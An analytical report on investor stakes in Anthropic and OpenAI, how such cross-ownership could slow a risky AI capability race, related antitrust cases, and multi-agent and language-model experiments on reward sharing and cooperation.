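Amazon now holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, these stakes are worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

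Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its percentage stake. It also owns notes that convert into shares, but its contract bars any conversion that would take its stake above 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing. If it converted all the notes, it would own 23.6%. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share. With the shares at $83, far above those prices, the notes should gain or lose nearly as much as the shares they convert into, so Amazon's exposure to changes in Anthropic's value is already close to 23.6%. Google has a similar cap at 14.99%.

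None of this stock carries votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that has 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. A company run by the seven co-founders owns that share. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic generally elects the majority of the board.

The figures for OpenAI are rougher. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, Siegler (March 2026) estimated the largest technology investors' stakes from funding rounds and company disclosures. Microsoft and Nvidia also own stakes in Anthropic. They committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively in late 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and both bought more in the private sale. The estimates of their Anthropic stakes come from Siegler (2026), *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*.

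| Holder | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI | Business with AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% (23.6% with all notes converted) | 2% to 6% | Sells its own Nova models, rents out computing power |
| Google | 13.4% | – | Sells its own Gemini models, rents out computing power |
| Microsoft | about 1.5% | about 23% | Resells Claude through its cloud |
| Nvidia | 2.5% to 3.5% | about 4% | Sells chips |
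| SoftBank | – | about 13% | Invests |

Amazon's range for OpenAI is wide because Amazon invested $15 billion at first and promised another $35 billion only if OpenAI met certain conditions.

Venture capital funds, which once avoided backing rival start-ups, have also invested in both companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* reported in February 2026 that Sequoia and Altimeter, both investors in OpenAI, were about to invest in Anthropic. By November, Sequoia had invested about $3 billion and Altimeter $2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Abu Dhabi's MGX, which had already invested in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, was also in talks with Anthropic. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, two of OpenAI's backers, have not invested in Anthropic.

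### A rival's stake, a supplier's stake and a fund's stake

Google's stake in Anthropic is the closest match to cross-ownership in economic theory. The stake runs in only one direction, and Google decides how hard Gemini competes with Claude. Google loses 13.4% of any profit it takes from Anthropic, much as Lyft would lose part of any profit it took from Uber if it owned a stake in it.

The stake is worth only about 4% of the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. That doesn't weaken the incentive, for the same reason that BP's other businesses didn't weaken Kuwait's incentive.

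Google and Amazon have a further interest in Anthropic's sales because they resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through such cloud marketplaces. When Google persuades one of its cloud customers to switch from Claude to Gemini, it loses both its fee and its share of Anthropic's profit, so its weight on Anthropic's earnings is higher than 0.134 for that customer.

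The largest payments between the companies probably matter less. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much it uses. Google will receive its minimum whether or not Anthropic wins the next customer, so the contract affects Google's choices only if Anthropic grows enough to need more than the minimum or does so badly that it can't pay.

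Nvidia owns a few percent of both OpenAI and Anthropic. At the midpoint of the estimate for its Anthropic stake, Nvidia would want OpenAI to put a weight of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75, on Anthropic's profit. For Microsoft, whose stakes are much more lopsided, the weight is 1.5 ÷ 23, or about 0.07. But Nvidia also sells chips, and labs that slowed down would presumably buy fewer of them. Since a supplier can gain from a fierce race whoever wins, Nvidia may not want the two labs to compete less hard.

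A fund that owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic can soften competition only by influencing managers. It is unlikely to do so at Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the votes, and under Salop and O'Brien's formula Anthropic would put almost no weight on OpenAI's profit. The formula fits Anthropic badly, because it would give no weight to the trust, which elects most of the directors but receives no income.

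Funds can also affect competition because large investors see confidential information. The Los Angeles Times reports that some start-ups fear a shared backer will pass their plans to a rival, and that some funds try to prevent this by assigning a different partner to each company. Anthropic has a similar problem with its cloud partners, who get "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to its prospectus.

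### What stakes would do to a race

AI companies compete on price and quality, but they also race to build more capable systems first, and haste can endanger everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled such a race using a number they called enmity. A team values its own victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's victory at 1 minus the enmity, so a team with high enmity takes more risks to avoid losing.

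A stake lowers enmity. If two teams race for a winner-take-all prize and each weights the other's earnings at 0.25, losing is worth a quarter as much as winning, so enmity is 0.75.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more recent model to calculate how fast labs would go. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A faster lab collects its earnings sooner and has a better chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. But speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab counts only the damage to its own value, which is a third of the total.

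A lab will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

hurdle = *N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

*N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate, here 0.25%. κ measures how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning. In this model, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, not operating profit. With κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25% a month. The percentages are hazard added up over the whole race, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

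If a common rule set one speed for all three labs to maximise their joint value, the hurdle would be only 0.25%. The labs would take 69 months to finish, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. When they race, they spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

These inputs are illustrative. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to capability research. The model is more useful for comparing incentives than for predicting a catastrophe.

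Gan then halves the prize's share of the total value, from 0.5 to 0.25, and leaves κ alone. The labs cut their research from 50% of computing power to 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. Gan's model contains no stakes. A smaller prize can resemble them, since a lab that shares in its rivals' earnings also has less to gain by beating them, but the two aren't quite the same.

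Suppose that each lab instead puts a weight λ on each rival's payoff. It then counts part of what its rivals lose when it takes the prize from them. It also counts part of the damage that a catastrophe would do to them, which a smaller prize wouldn't make it do. For equal labs, adding these two effects to Gan's equations gives

hurdle = [*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π × (1 − λ)] ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1) × λ]

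Without stakes this is Gan's original hurdle, and at λ = 1 it equals *r*, the same as under the common rule. In Gan's model, equal labs with the same hurdle go at the same speed. The probabilities that Gan reports for other cases can therefore be matched to the weights that lead to the same hurdle:

| Weight on each rival's payoff λ | Hurdle per month | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.25% | 75% |
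| 0.23 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 0.42 | 2.75% | 33% |
| 0.83 | 0.75% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 6% |

A mutual weight of about 0.23 therefore has the same effect as halving the prize. To reach it, each lab would have to own about 18.5% of each of the other two, so rivals would hold 37% of every lab. No group of leading AI companies holds stakes in each other close to that size.

The effect persists but is somewhat smaller when Gan fits the model to a full-speed probability of 25% instead of 75%. This lowers the racing hurdle to about 1.7%, and a mutual weight of 0.25 would cut it to about 1%. That is a fall of roughly two fifths, compared with nearly half in the main case.

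Existing stakes run in only one direction. If one of Gan's three labs owned 13.4% of one rival, as Google does, its hurdle would fall only to about 6.8% while the other labs' hurdles stayed at 8.25%. A lab with this stake wouldn't cut its research to 10% of its computing power, and Gan finds that even a cut that large lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 68%, because the lab's rivals hardly slow down.

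One firm's restraint has a better result in another model, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. Rivals respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, when labs move at nearly equal speeds, rivals respond by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and by speeding up if it is small.

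Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms may keep racing even when they expect the race to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had dropped out, and staying in at least gives it a chance to win. A stake in the other firms would weaken this reason to stay in, since a firm that dropped out would still receive part of the winner's earnings.

### What the owners and the labs have done

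Anthropic's plans fit the prediction that a passive stake doesn't change the target's incentives. Amazon and Google were already its largest outside shareholders when it filed to list its shares in October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate its research. The final prospectus lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors as well as investors, and warns that the cloud companies may put their own need for computing power ahead of Anthropic's.

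It is harder to tell whether the shareholders compete less. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told government officials that researchers had used Anthropic's Fable 5 model to get information for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* that the government then ordered Anthropic to shut down two models. If the report is right, Amazon's very large financial interest in Anthropic didn't stop it from raising a concern that could seriously harm Anthropic.

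But this doesn't show that Amazon ignored its stake. An owner that expected a serious attack to cost Anthropic more than a shutdown would also have had reason to speak up, as would a cloud company that resells the model. Amazon could also have gained as a competitor.

Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI are better documented. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) draws on emails that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In them, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, but feared that it would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and then share a major innovation with Microsoft's competitors. The emails suggest that Microsoft bought its stake partly to protect its position in cloud computing.

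Sharma also cites evidence that Microsoft executives gave their views on who should sit on OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023, when the previous board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. An investor with few formal rights can still have a lot of influence over a company that depends on its money and computers. Amazon and Google could have similar influence over Anthropic despite holding nonvoting shares, because Anthropic depends on them for computing power.

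None of these episodes shows how prices or the speed of research would have differed without the stakes. That question was hard to answer even for airlines, where researchers could compare thousands of routes. There are only a few leading AI companies, and the same large partners have invested in several of them at about the same time.

### How the law treats minority stakes

The Clayton Act, the main US merger law, allows a company to buy shares in a competitor purely as an investment, as long as it doesn't use them to reduce competition. This makes passive stakes easier to defend, but Guideline 11 of the Department of Justice's merger guidelines covers them too.

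Sharma argues that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is exactly what this guideline describes, and that regulators should make the large technology companies unwind their holdings. The argument relies heavily on a January staff report by the FTC (2025) on partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. According to Sharma, the report explains how deals that exchange cloud services for equity tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace, and make it harder for new cloud providers and independent labs to compete. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry behind the report when she led the FTC, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about.

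The report was a study, not a lawsuit. Sharma's case for breaking up the holdings also rests on a separate claim that they are inflating a financial bubble. An investor's reasons for buying a stake don't show that the stake reduced competition. Cloud companies have supplied much of the money and computing power that let OpenAI and Anthropic grow into serious competitors, so there might have been less competition without these deals.

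A lawsuit over coal has gone further than anything involving AI. Texas leads a group of states that accuse the fund managers BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard of using their combined shareholdings to get US coal companies to produce less, which allegedly raised energy prices. The Department of Justice and the FTC filed a statement supporting the suit, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026).

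Vanguard settled with 13 states in February 2026 and agreed to pay $29.5 million. It promised not to direct companies' strategies, threaten to sell its shares to influence them, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals. It will also let more of its investors choose how their shares vote. Vanguard kept its holdings in competing coal companies.

That remedy makes sense for common owners, who can soften competition only through the managers of the companies they own, but it would do little about Google's stake in Anthropic. Google could make all of Vanguard's promises and still lose 13.4 cents for each dollar of profit it took from Anthropic, so the stake would still affect Google's own decisions about Gemini. To remove that incentive, a regulator would have to make Google sell its shares or give up its claim on the profits.

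BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the coal case. Jarvis (2026) reported in Law360 in November that they had narrowed it, but that a federal judge in Texas let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of residents who buy electricity.

The coal case could matter to people who hope that shared owners will slow AI down. The states allege that investors reduced coal output while claiming to act for environmental reasons. Investors who pressed OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models for safety might face a similar accusation, even if their concern was sincere.

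In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo for running a cartel while Delivery Hero owned a minority of Glovo's shares. The companies had agreed not to hire each other's staff, exchanged sensitive business information and divided up national markets. The Commission found that the stake had helped them collude, though owning part of a competitor wasn't illegal in itself. AI companies with stakes in one another would run the same legal risk if they used those stakes to swap confidential plans.

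### Who pays when the race slows

Stakes soften competition on price as well as speed, and in the earlier Cournot market, customers lost more than the firms gained. If AI labs held large stakes in each other, their customers could lose in the same way, even if everyone became safer.

The effect on customers also depends on what labs do with the computing power they stop using for research. In Gan's model it goes to serving customers, who would get more use out of current AI models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model has no prices or demand, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

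People who neither buy from the labs nor own them have the most to gain from a slower race, but stakes don't make the labs consider them. A lab that puts a weight of 1 on every rival's payoff counts the damage that a catastrophe would do to all of the labs but still ignores the damage to everyone else. The 6% in Gan's coordinated case is therefore the risk that would suit the labs, and the public might want an even slower race.

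A common rule on speed could slow research without giving the labs a reason to raise prices. Gan suggests that competition policy should distinguish rules on research speed and safety from agreements on prices or output, but acknowledges that the model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption harmless. US guidance already allows regulators to weigh the benefits of some research ventures and shared technical standards against their harm to competition.

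The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, contains no such rule. The signatories promised safety controls and outside audits but set no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab has as much reason to race as before. Even so, Gan cites lawyers who say the companies' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

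## Do AI agents that own shares of each other's rewards cooperate more?

AI agents that own shares of each other's rewards usually cooperate more in the few simple games where researchers have tried it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually repeats those that earn it a higher numerical reward. In a social dilemma, each agent earns more by acting selfishly, but they all earn less if everyone does so than if everyone cooperates. Agents that learn only from their own rewards in such games usually end up acting selfishly. If they also receive a fixed share of each other's rewards, they often learn to cooperate, even without splitting all rewards equally. There is less evidence that agents will set up the shares themselves.

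### How much an agent has to give away

In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both defect.

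Suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its points and gives the rest to the other. If B cooperates, A ends up with 3 points by cooperating and 5 × *s* by defecting, since B then earns nothing to share. Cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.6. If B defects, A ends up with 5 × (1 − *s*) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if *s* is below 0.8. An agent that keeps less than 60% of its points should therefore cooperate whatever the other agent does, which makes cooperation a dominant strategy. At exactly 60%, it has nothing to gain by defecting.

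| Share each agent keeps | Profit weight λ | Nash equilibrium | Combined points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | Below 0.25 | Both defect | 2 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.25 to 0.67 | One cooperates, the other defects | 5 |
| Less than 60% | Above 0.67 | Both cooperate | 6 |

In the middle row, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. If both keep 70%, the defector ends up with 3.5 points and the cooperator with 1.5, which is still better for the cooperator than the 1 point it would get if both defected. (The agents could also choose at random, and would then sometimes both defect.)

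Two firms that choose quantities can face this same game. Suppose each firm in the earlier market must choose between making 30 units, as it does without stakes, and 22.5 units, as it would as half of a merged firm. As before, each earns 1,012.50 if both make 22.5 and 900 if both make 30. If they choose differently, the firm making 30 earns 1,125 and the other earns 843.75. Multiplying the prisoner's dilemma payoffs by 56.25 and adding 843.75 gives these profits, so the thresholds are the same.

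If the firms can choose between only two quantities, a profit weight just above 0.67 leads both to make 22.5 units, exactly as in a full merger. The same weight gives them only 93% of the gain from merging when they can choose any quantity. A firm that cuts its output gradually loses almost no profit on the first unit it cuts, but on the last it loses as much as its rival gains, so only a weight of 1 makes it cut all the way to 22.5. With two options, each firm has only one decision to make, and any weight large enough to change that decision has the full effect.

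Smaller stakes can have no effect. If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma each gave the other 10% of their points, both would still defect. But in the quantity market, the same swap gave the firms about a quarter of the gain from merging.

### When more than two agents contribute

In a public goods game, each of *n* agents can put a unit into a common fund. The fund multiplies the unit by *r* and divides the result equally, so every agent receives *r*/*n*. If *r* is between 1 and *n*, each contribution raises the group's total reward but lowers the contributor's own.

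Suppose each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. A contributor still gives up a whole unit, but it bears only a fraction *s* of the cost, because the others' shares of its reward shrink too. Everyone receives the same payout from the fund, so exchanging parts of the payout changes nothing. Contributing one unit changes the agent's final reward by

*r*/*n* − *s*

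An agent does better by contributing, whatever the others do, if the share of its own reward it keeps (*s*) is below *r*/*n*, where *r* is the fund's multiplier and *n* is the number of agents. With four agents and a fund that doubles contributions, all of them will contribute as long as each keeps less than half of its reward. Under full pooling, each would keep only a quarter. With 20 agents, each would have to keep less than a tenth.

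Agents must keep a smaller share of their own rewards to cooperate fully if the last part of a contribution is worth less than the first. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) describe such a public goods game in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. For example, a fund might triple the first half-unit that each of four agents contributes and multiply the second by 1.5. Agents that keep less than 75% of their reward will then contribute the first half-unit, but they will contribute both only if they keep less than 37.5%. If the fund multiplied the second half-unit by barely more than 1, the agents would need almost full pooling to contribute everything, like firms that can choose any quantity.

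### Sharing with the agents that matter

An earlier paper by Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation remains dominant. For a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the level is 75%. The paper's results are mathematical and involve no trained agents.

They extended this game to larger groups. An agent that defects gains 1 point, while an agent that cooperates gives the others 3 points in total, split equally. If each of the *n* agents shares its reward equally with all the others, cooperation is worthwhile only when each keeps at most 3 ÷ (*n* + 2) of its reward. That is 60% with three agents, 25% with ten and about 3% with a hundred. The limit falls because each agent in a large group receives only a tiny part of the benefit from another's cooperation, so it has to give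 away nearly all of its reward.

Agents can keep much more of their own rewards and still cooperate if only a few others affect them. Suppose the agents sit in a circle and each one's cooperation gives 3 points to the neighbour on its right. If each agent gives a quarter of its reward to the neighbour on its left, whose cooperation benefits it, cooperation is dominant and everyone keeps 75%, however large the circle. If they shared equally with everyone instead, each could keep only 60% with three agents and 25% with ten, as before. Even if each agent affects everyone, but its effect halves with each step around the circle, the agents can keep about 43% however many there are. A few stakes between the agents that affect each other most can therefore work as well as stakes between all of them.

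Willis and colleagues wrote a program that finds the best set of transfers by checking every combination of choices. On a laptop, it took under 2 seconds for 13 agents and 86 seconds for 17. The time roughly tripled with each extra agent, so this method isn't practical for large groups.

Equal shares don't work well if identical agents need to act differently. In one example, three agents earn the most in total when exactly two of them cooperate. If each keeps 60% of its own reward, any outcome with two cooperators is a Nash equilibrium, but the agents don't know which of them should defect. They could agree in advance on who defects and choose unequal transfers that make each agent's assigned action its best choice, but then each could keep only 27% of its own reward.

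Cooperation through these swaps works in a single round, without the punishment that tacit collusion between firms that meet repeatedly depends on. The self-interest level is the same if the agents know they will play a fixed number of rounds. But Willis and colleagues assume that the transfers are binding and that all the agents value rewards in the same currency.

### Agents that trade their own shares

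In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares* (Kölle, Matheis and colleagues, 2023), pairs of agents learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent lost 1 point per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. A lone defector lost nothing, while its partner lost 3. Cooperation is dominant in this game if each agent keeps less than two thirds of its reward.

The agents learned by an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how much reward to expect. Kölle and colleagues compared five versions of the game:

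| Version | Who decided on sharing | Combined reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | – | −4 |
| Equal split of all rewards | The researchers | −2 |
| Choice each round of whether to share | The agents | −4 |
| Trading shares in blocks of 50% | The agents | −2, after slow learning |
| Trading shares in blocks of 10% | The agents | −2 |

The agents cooperated when the researchers imposed an equal split, as the theory predicts. But when the agents could choose each round whether to share, they learned to defect. The game pooled their rewards only if both chose to share. An agent whose partner shared and cooperated did best by refusing to share and defecting, because it then lost nothing.

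In the two trading versions, each agent started with all of its own reward and could exchange shares one for one if both agents wanted to. The agents learned to cooperate on their own. With blocks of 50%, learning was slow, and the agents moved towards mutual defection before recovering. With blocks of 10%, holding about 40% of its own reward and 60% of its partner's seemed to keep each agent from defecting. That split gives a profit weight of 1.5, well above the 0.5 needed in theory. By that measure, each agent could have kept 60% of its own reward.

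Trading probably worked better than round-by-round sharing because an agent couldn't take its shares back without its partner's consent. This kept it from agreeing to share and then withdrawing just before it defected, as binding stakes also do.

The market was very simple, with no prices on shares. This suits two identical agents but wouldn't suit agents with very different prospects. Kölle and colleagues are unsure whether agents would always find a stable division of shares, and they suggest adding a broker to set prices.

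They also tested a clean-up game, in which agents move around a small grid and earn a point for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in a river on the far side of the grid, and apples stop growing unless an agent clears it, which earns nothing. Without reward sharing, two agents earned very little. When the researchers split all rewards equally, the agent that started near the river learned to clean it and the other learned to pick apples.

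In another version, before the game began, each agent proposed what share of its own reward to keep, and both kept the higher of the two proposed shares. Either could prevent sharing by proposing 100%. The agents again learned to divide the work, but their combined reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues couldn't tell whether it would stay there. In a game with three agents, one learned to clean when the agents could hold shares in each other's rewards, and none did without shares.

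### Larger groups and longer games

In 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues set the shares themselves and looked for the largest share of their own rewards that agents could keep and still learn to cooperate. They trained the agents on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of agents, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that changes an agent's behaviour in small steps.

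Willis and colleagues used two seven-agent games, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. In Commons Harvest, agents pick apples from patches where fewer apples regrow as more are picked, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. Clean Up involves a polluted river and is much like the game Kölle and colleagues used. When agents did not share rewards, groups of up to four sustained the apple patches in Commons Harvest, while groups of five or more soon depleted them.

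They then took the agents that had learned without sharing and gradually raised the amount those agents shared, with 9,000 rounds of training at each stage. This was a hard test because the agents had to abandon selfish behaviour they had already learned. The table gives the average combined reward over five training runs. With seven agents, the weight each agent puts on another agent's reward is (1 − *s*) ÷ (6 × *s*).

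| Share each agent keeps | Profit weight λ | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 0.2 | 208 | – |
| 33% | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 18% | 0.75 | – | 4,313 |

In Commons Harvest, the combined reward nearly doubled when the share of their own rewards that agents kept fell from 33% to 29%, and it didn't rise further when they shared more. In Clean Up, it was highest when they kept 25%. Under full pooling, each agent would have kept 14%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, agents with partial stakes in each other's rewards earned as much as they did with identical goals.

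The exact thresholds are uncertain. Willis and colleagues defined the threshold as the largest share that didn't do significantly worse than the best one, and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. In Clean Up, the p-value for 29% was 0.06, so the more usual cutoff of 0.05 would have put the threshold at 29% rather than 25%. Five runs is also a small number, and at 33% in Commons Harvest the results varied so much that some runs had probably recovered while others hadn't.

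Sharing rewards also led the agents to specialise. In a recording of Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full-time and never picked an apple, and its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

When Willis and colleagues trained agents that hadn't first learned to be selfish, those that kept slightly more of their own rewards than the threshold also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. Agents at the threshold did best in both games, even better than agents that pooled all their rewards. Willis and colleagues suggest that full pooling makes it harder for an agent to tell which rewards its own actions earned, and some agents may learn to do little.

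Even the cooperative agents coordinated badly. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together earned less than one agent playing alone. With rewards fully pooled, all seven would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh picked the apples. Sharing rewards gave the agents a reason to want a high total, but they still got in each other's way.

Sharing rewards didn't help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms. Its five agents can eat mushrooms that reward only the eater or mushrooms that reward everyone. Willis and colleagues found that the game wasn't a social dilemma after all. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so a selfish agent that eats the ones that reward everyone benefits later when others eat them too.

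These agents didn't have to agree to the shares and couldn't back out of them. Each one learned from a reward that combined its own earnings with the others'. Rewriting each agent's goal to include the others' earnings with the same weights would have produced the same rewards, so the experiments test partly merged goals as much as stakes. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) groups reward shares with contracts that involve payments, separately from methods that make agents care directly about each other's rewards. That distinction matters when agents negotiate their own shares, as they did in the trading experiments, but it doesn't affect learning when researchers set the rewards.

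### Language-model agents

No published study appears to have given language-model agents percentage stakes in each other's earnings. In the closest experiments, the models agreed on payments instead.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. On a scale where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 the result if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 when they played once without any way to make agreements. Repeating the game with the same partners raised the average to 0.59.

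The average reached 0.80 when the models could make contracts that moved points between players depending on what each player did. The models proposed contracts, voted on them, then accepted or rejected the winner. A stake would be simpler to write because it depends only on what each player earns. Cooperation would be the dominant strategy if each player kept less than two thirds of its points in the prisoner's dilemma, or less than half in the three-player public goods game. Nobody has tested whether language models would notice this incentive and change their behaviour.

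A stake would work differently in the trust game. One player decides whether to invest, and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first invests, each earns 10 points if the second shares, and the second keeps all 20 if it doesn't. If the first doesn't invest and the second wouldn't have shared, each earns 4.

If each player keeps 70% of its points and gives 30% to the other, the second player still does best by keeping the proceeds, because each point it keeps is one the first player loses. But the first player invests anyway, since it ends up with 6 points rather than 4, and the second ends up with 14. The total is as high as possible even though the second player never cooperates. A stake below full pooling discourages an agent from destroying value, but not from taking value from the other agent.

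The agreements in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) are more like stakes. Two copies of the same language model cross a board by paying chips that match the colour of each square, and each starts with nearly all its chips in one colour. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left. Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but without contracts they failed to pay 32% of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips.

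In one version, a player could promise to give the other up to 20 points if the promiser reached the goal, and the game enforced the promise. This gave the other player a reason to help the promiser finish but, unlike a percentage stake, no reason to care how many chips the promiser had left.

The models often agreed on very unequal terms. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, only one player stood to receive points from the other in 39% of cases, and in 74% with the two Qwen models. When the models instead agreed which squares to pay for, they gave each player the same number of squares in 49% of cases on those boards. Wyse and colleagues used six models, all from 2025, and most of them played each board only once with each type of contract.

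How a contract was recorded also affected how well it worked. On boards where neither player could finish without the other, both finished 61% of the time with no contract and 79% when a program recorded and enforced which squares each would pay for. When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it, both finished only 46% of the time, partly because the players relied on the contract and refused further trades they still needed. A stake is a percentage of a score, which is easy to write as code, so it could avoid that problem in a game where the program already keeps the score.

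## When do agents with stakes in each other act like one agent with a joint utility?

Two agents with stakes in each other act like a single agent only in special cases. If each keeps most of its own earnings, they still want different things. If they pool all their earnings, both want the pool to grow, but they can still disagree about which risks to take and what is likely to happen. Pooling earnings also differs from merging into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, because an agent with 80% of the weight in that sum usually doesn't get 80% of the money.

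### Partial swaps, full pooling and a single agent

Suppose A receives a fraction *a* of its own earnings and a fraction *b* of B's, and B receives the rest of both. Their incomes are

A: *a* × *π*ₐ + *b* × *π*ᵦ

B: (1 − *a*) × *π*ₐ + (1 − *b*) × *π*ᵦ

The two agents rank every option in the same order only if they value the two profits in the same ratio, so *b* ÷ *a* must equal (1 − *b*) ÷ (1 − *a*). That happens only when *a* = *b*, which means each agent owns the same fraction of one business as it does of the other.

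In the 30% swap from earlier, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.3. If an option moves a dollar of profit from B's business to A's, A gains 40 cents and B loses 40 cents, so they disagree about it. In the quantity market, they also earn less than they could because they produce 52.5 units between them. A single agent would produce 45 however it weighted the two profits. If it cared more about A's profit, it would have A produce all 45. No weighted sum of the two profits therefore describes what the partners do.

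A partial swap can produce the best joint outcome when the agents have few options. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents reached that outcome when each kept less than 60% of its own points.

Under full pooling, all earnings go into one pot that the agents divide in fixed shares, which needn't be equal. If A gives B 20% of its earnings and B gives A 80% of its own, A owns 80% of the pot and B owns 20%. Each has a profit weight of 1 on the other's earnings, so both want the largest possible pot. Changing the division to 60/40 would make B richer but wouldn't change what either agent wants the two businesses to do.

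Even so, two agents need more than a shared goal to act like one agent. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, describes a team as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions, possibly with different information. Suppose two agents that pool their earnings can each serve one of two towns, and each town is worth 10 to whoever serves it first. Both want to earn 20 in total, but if they can't communicate, they may go to the same town and earn only 10 between them.

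Communication doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose the pot is 10 if both agents adopt a new system, 6 if both keep the old one, and 0 if only one switches. Both keeping the old system is a Nash equilibrium, because either agent would shrink the pot by switching alone. If neither trusts the other to switch, both can end up keeping the old system. A single agent controlling both businesses would switch them together.

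### An 80% weight is not an 80% share

Suppose a successor to A and B weights A's utility at 0.8 and B's at 0.2, and has $100 to divide between them.

If each utility is linear in money, so that every dollar is worth as much as the last, then each dollar given to A adds 0.8 to the sum and each dollar given to B adds 0.2. The successor therefore gives A the whole $100, and it would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. With weights of exactly 0.5 each, every way of dividing the money gives the same sum. So no choice of weights makes the successor prefer an 80/20 division.

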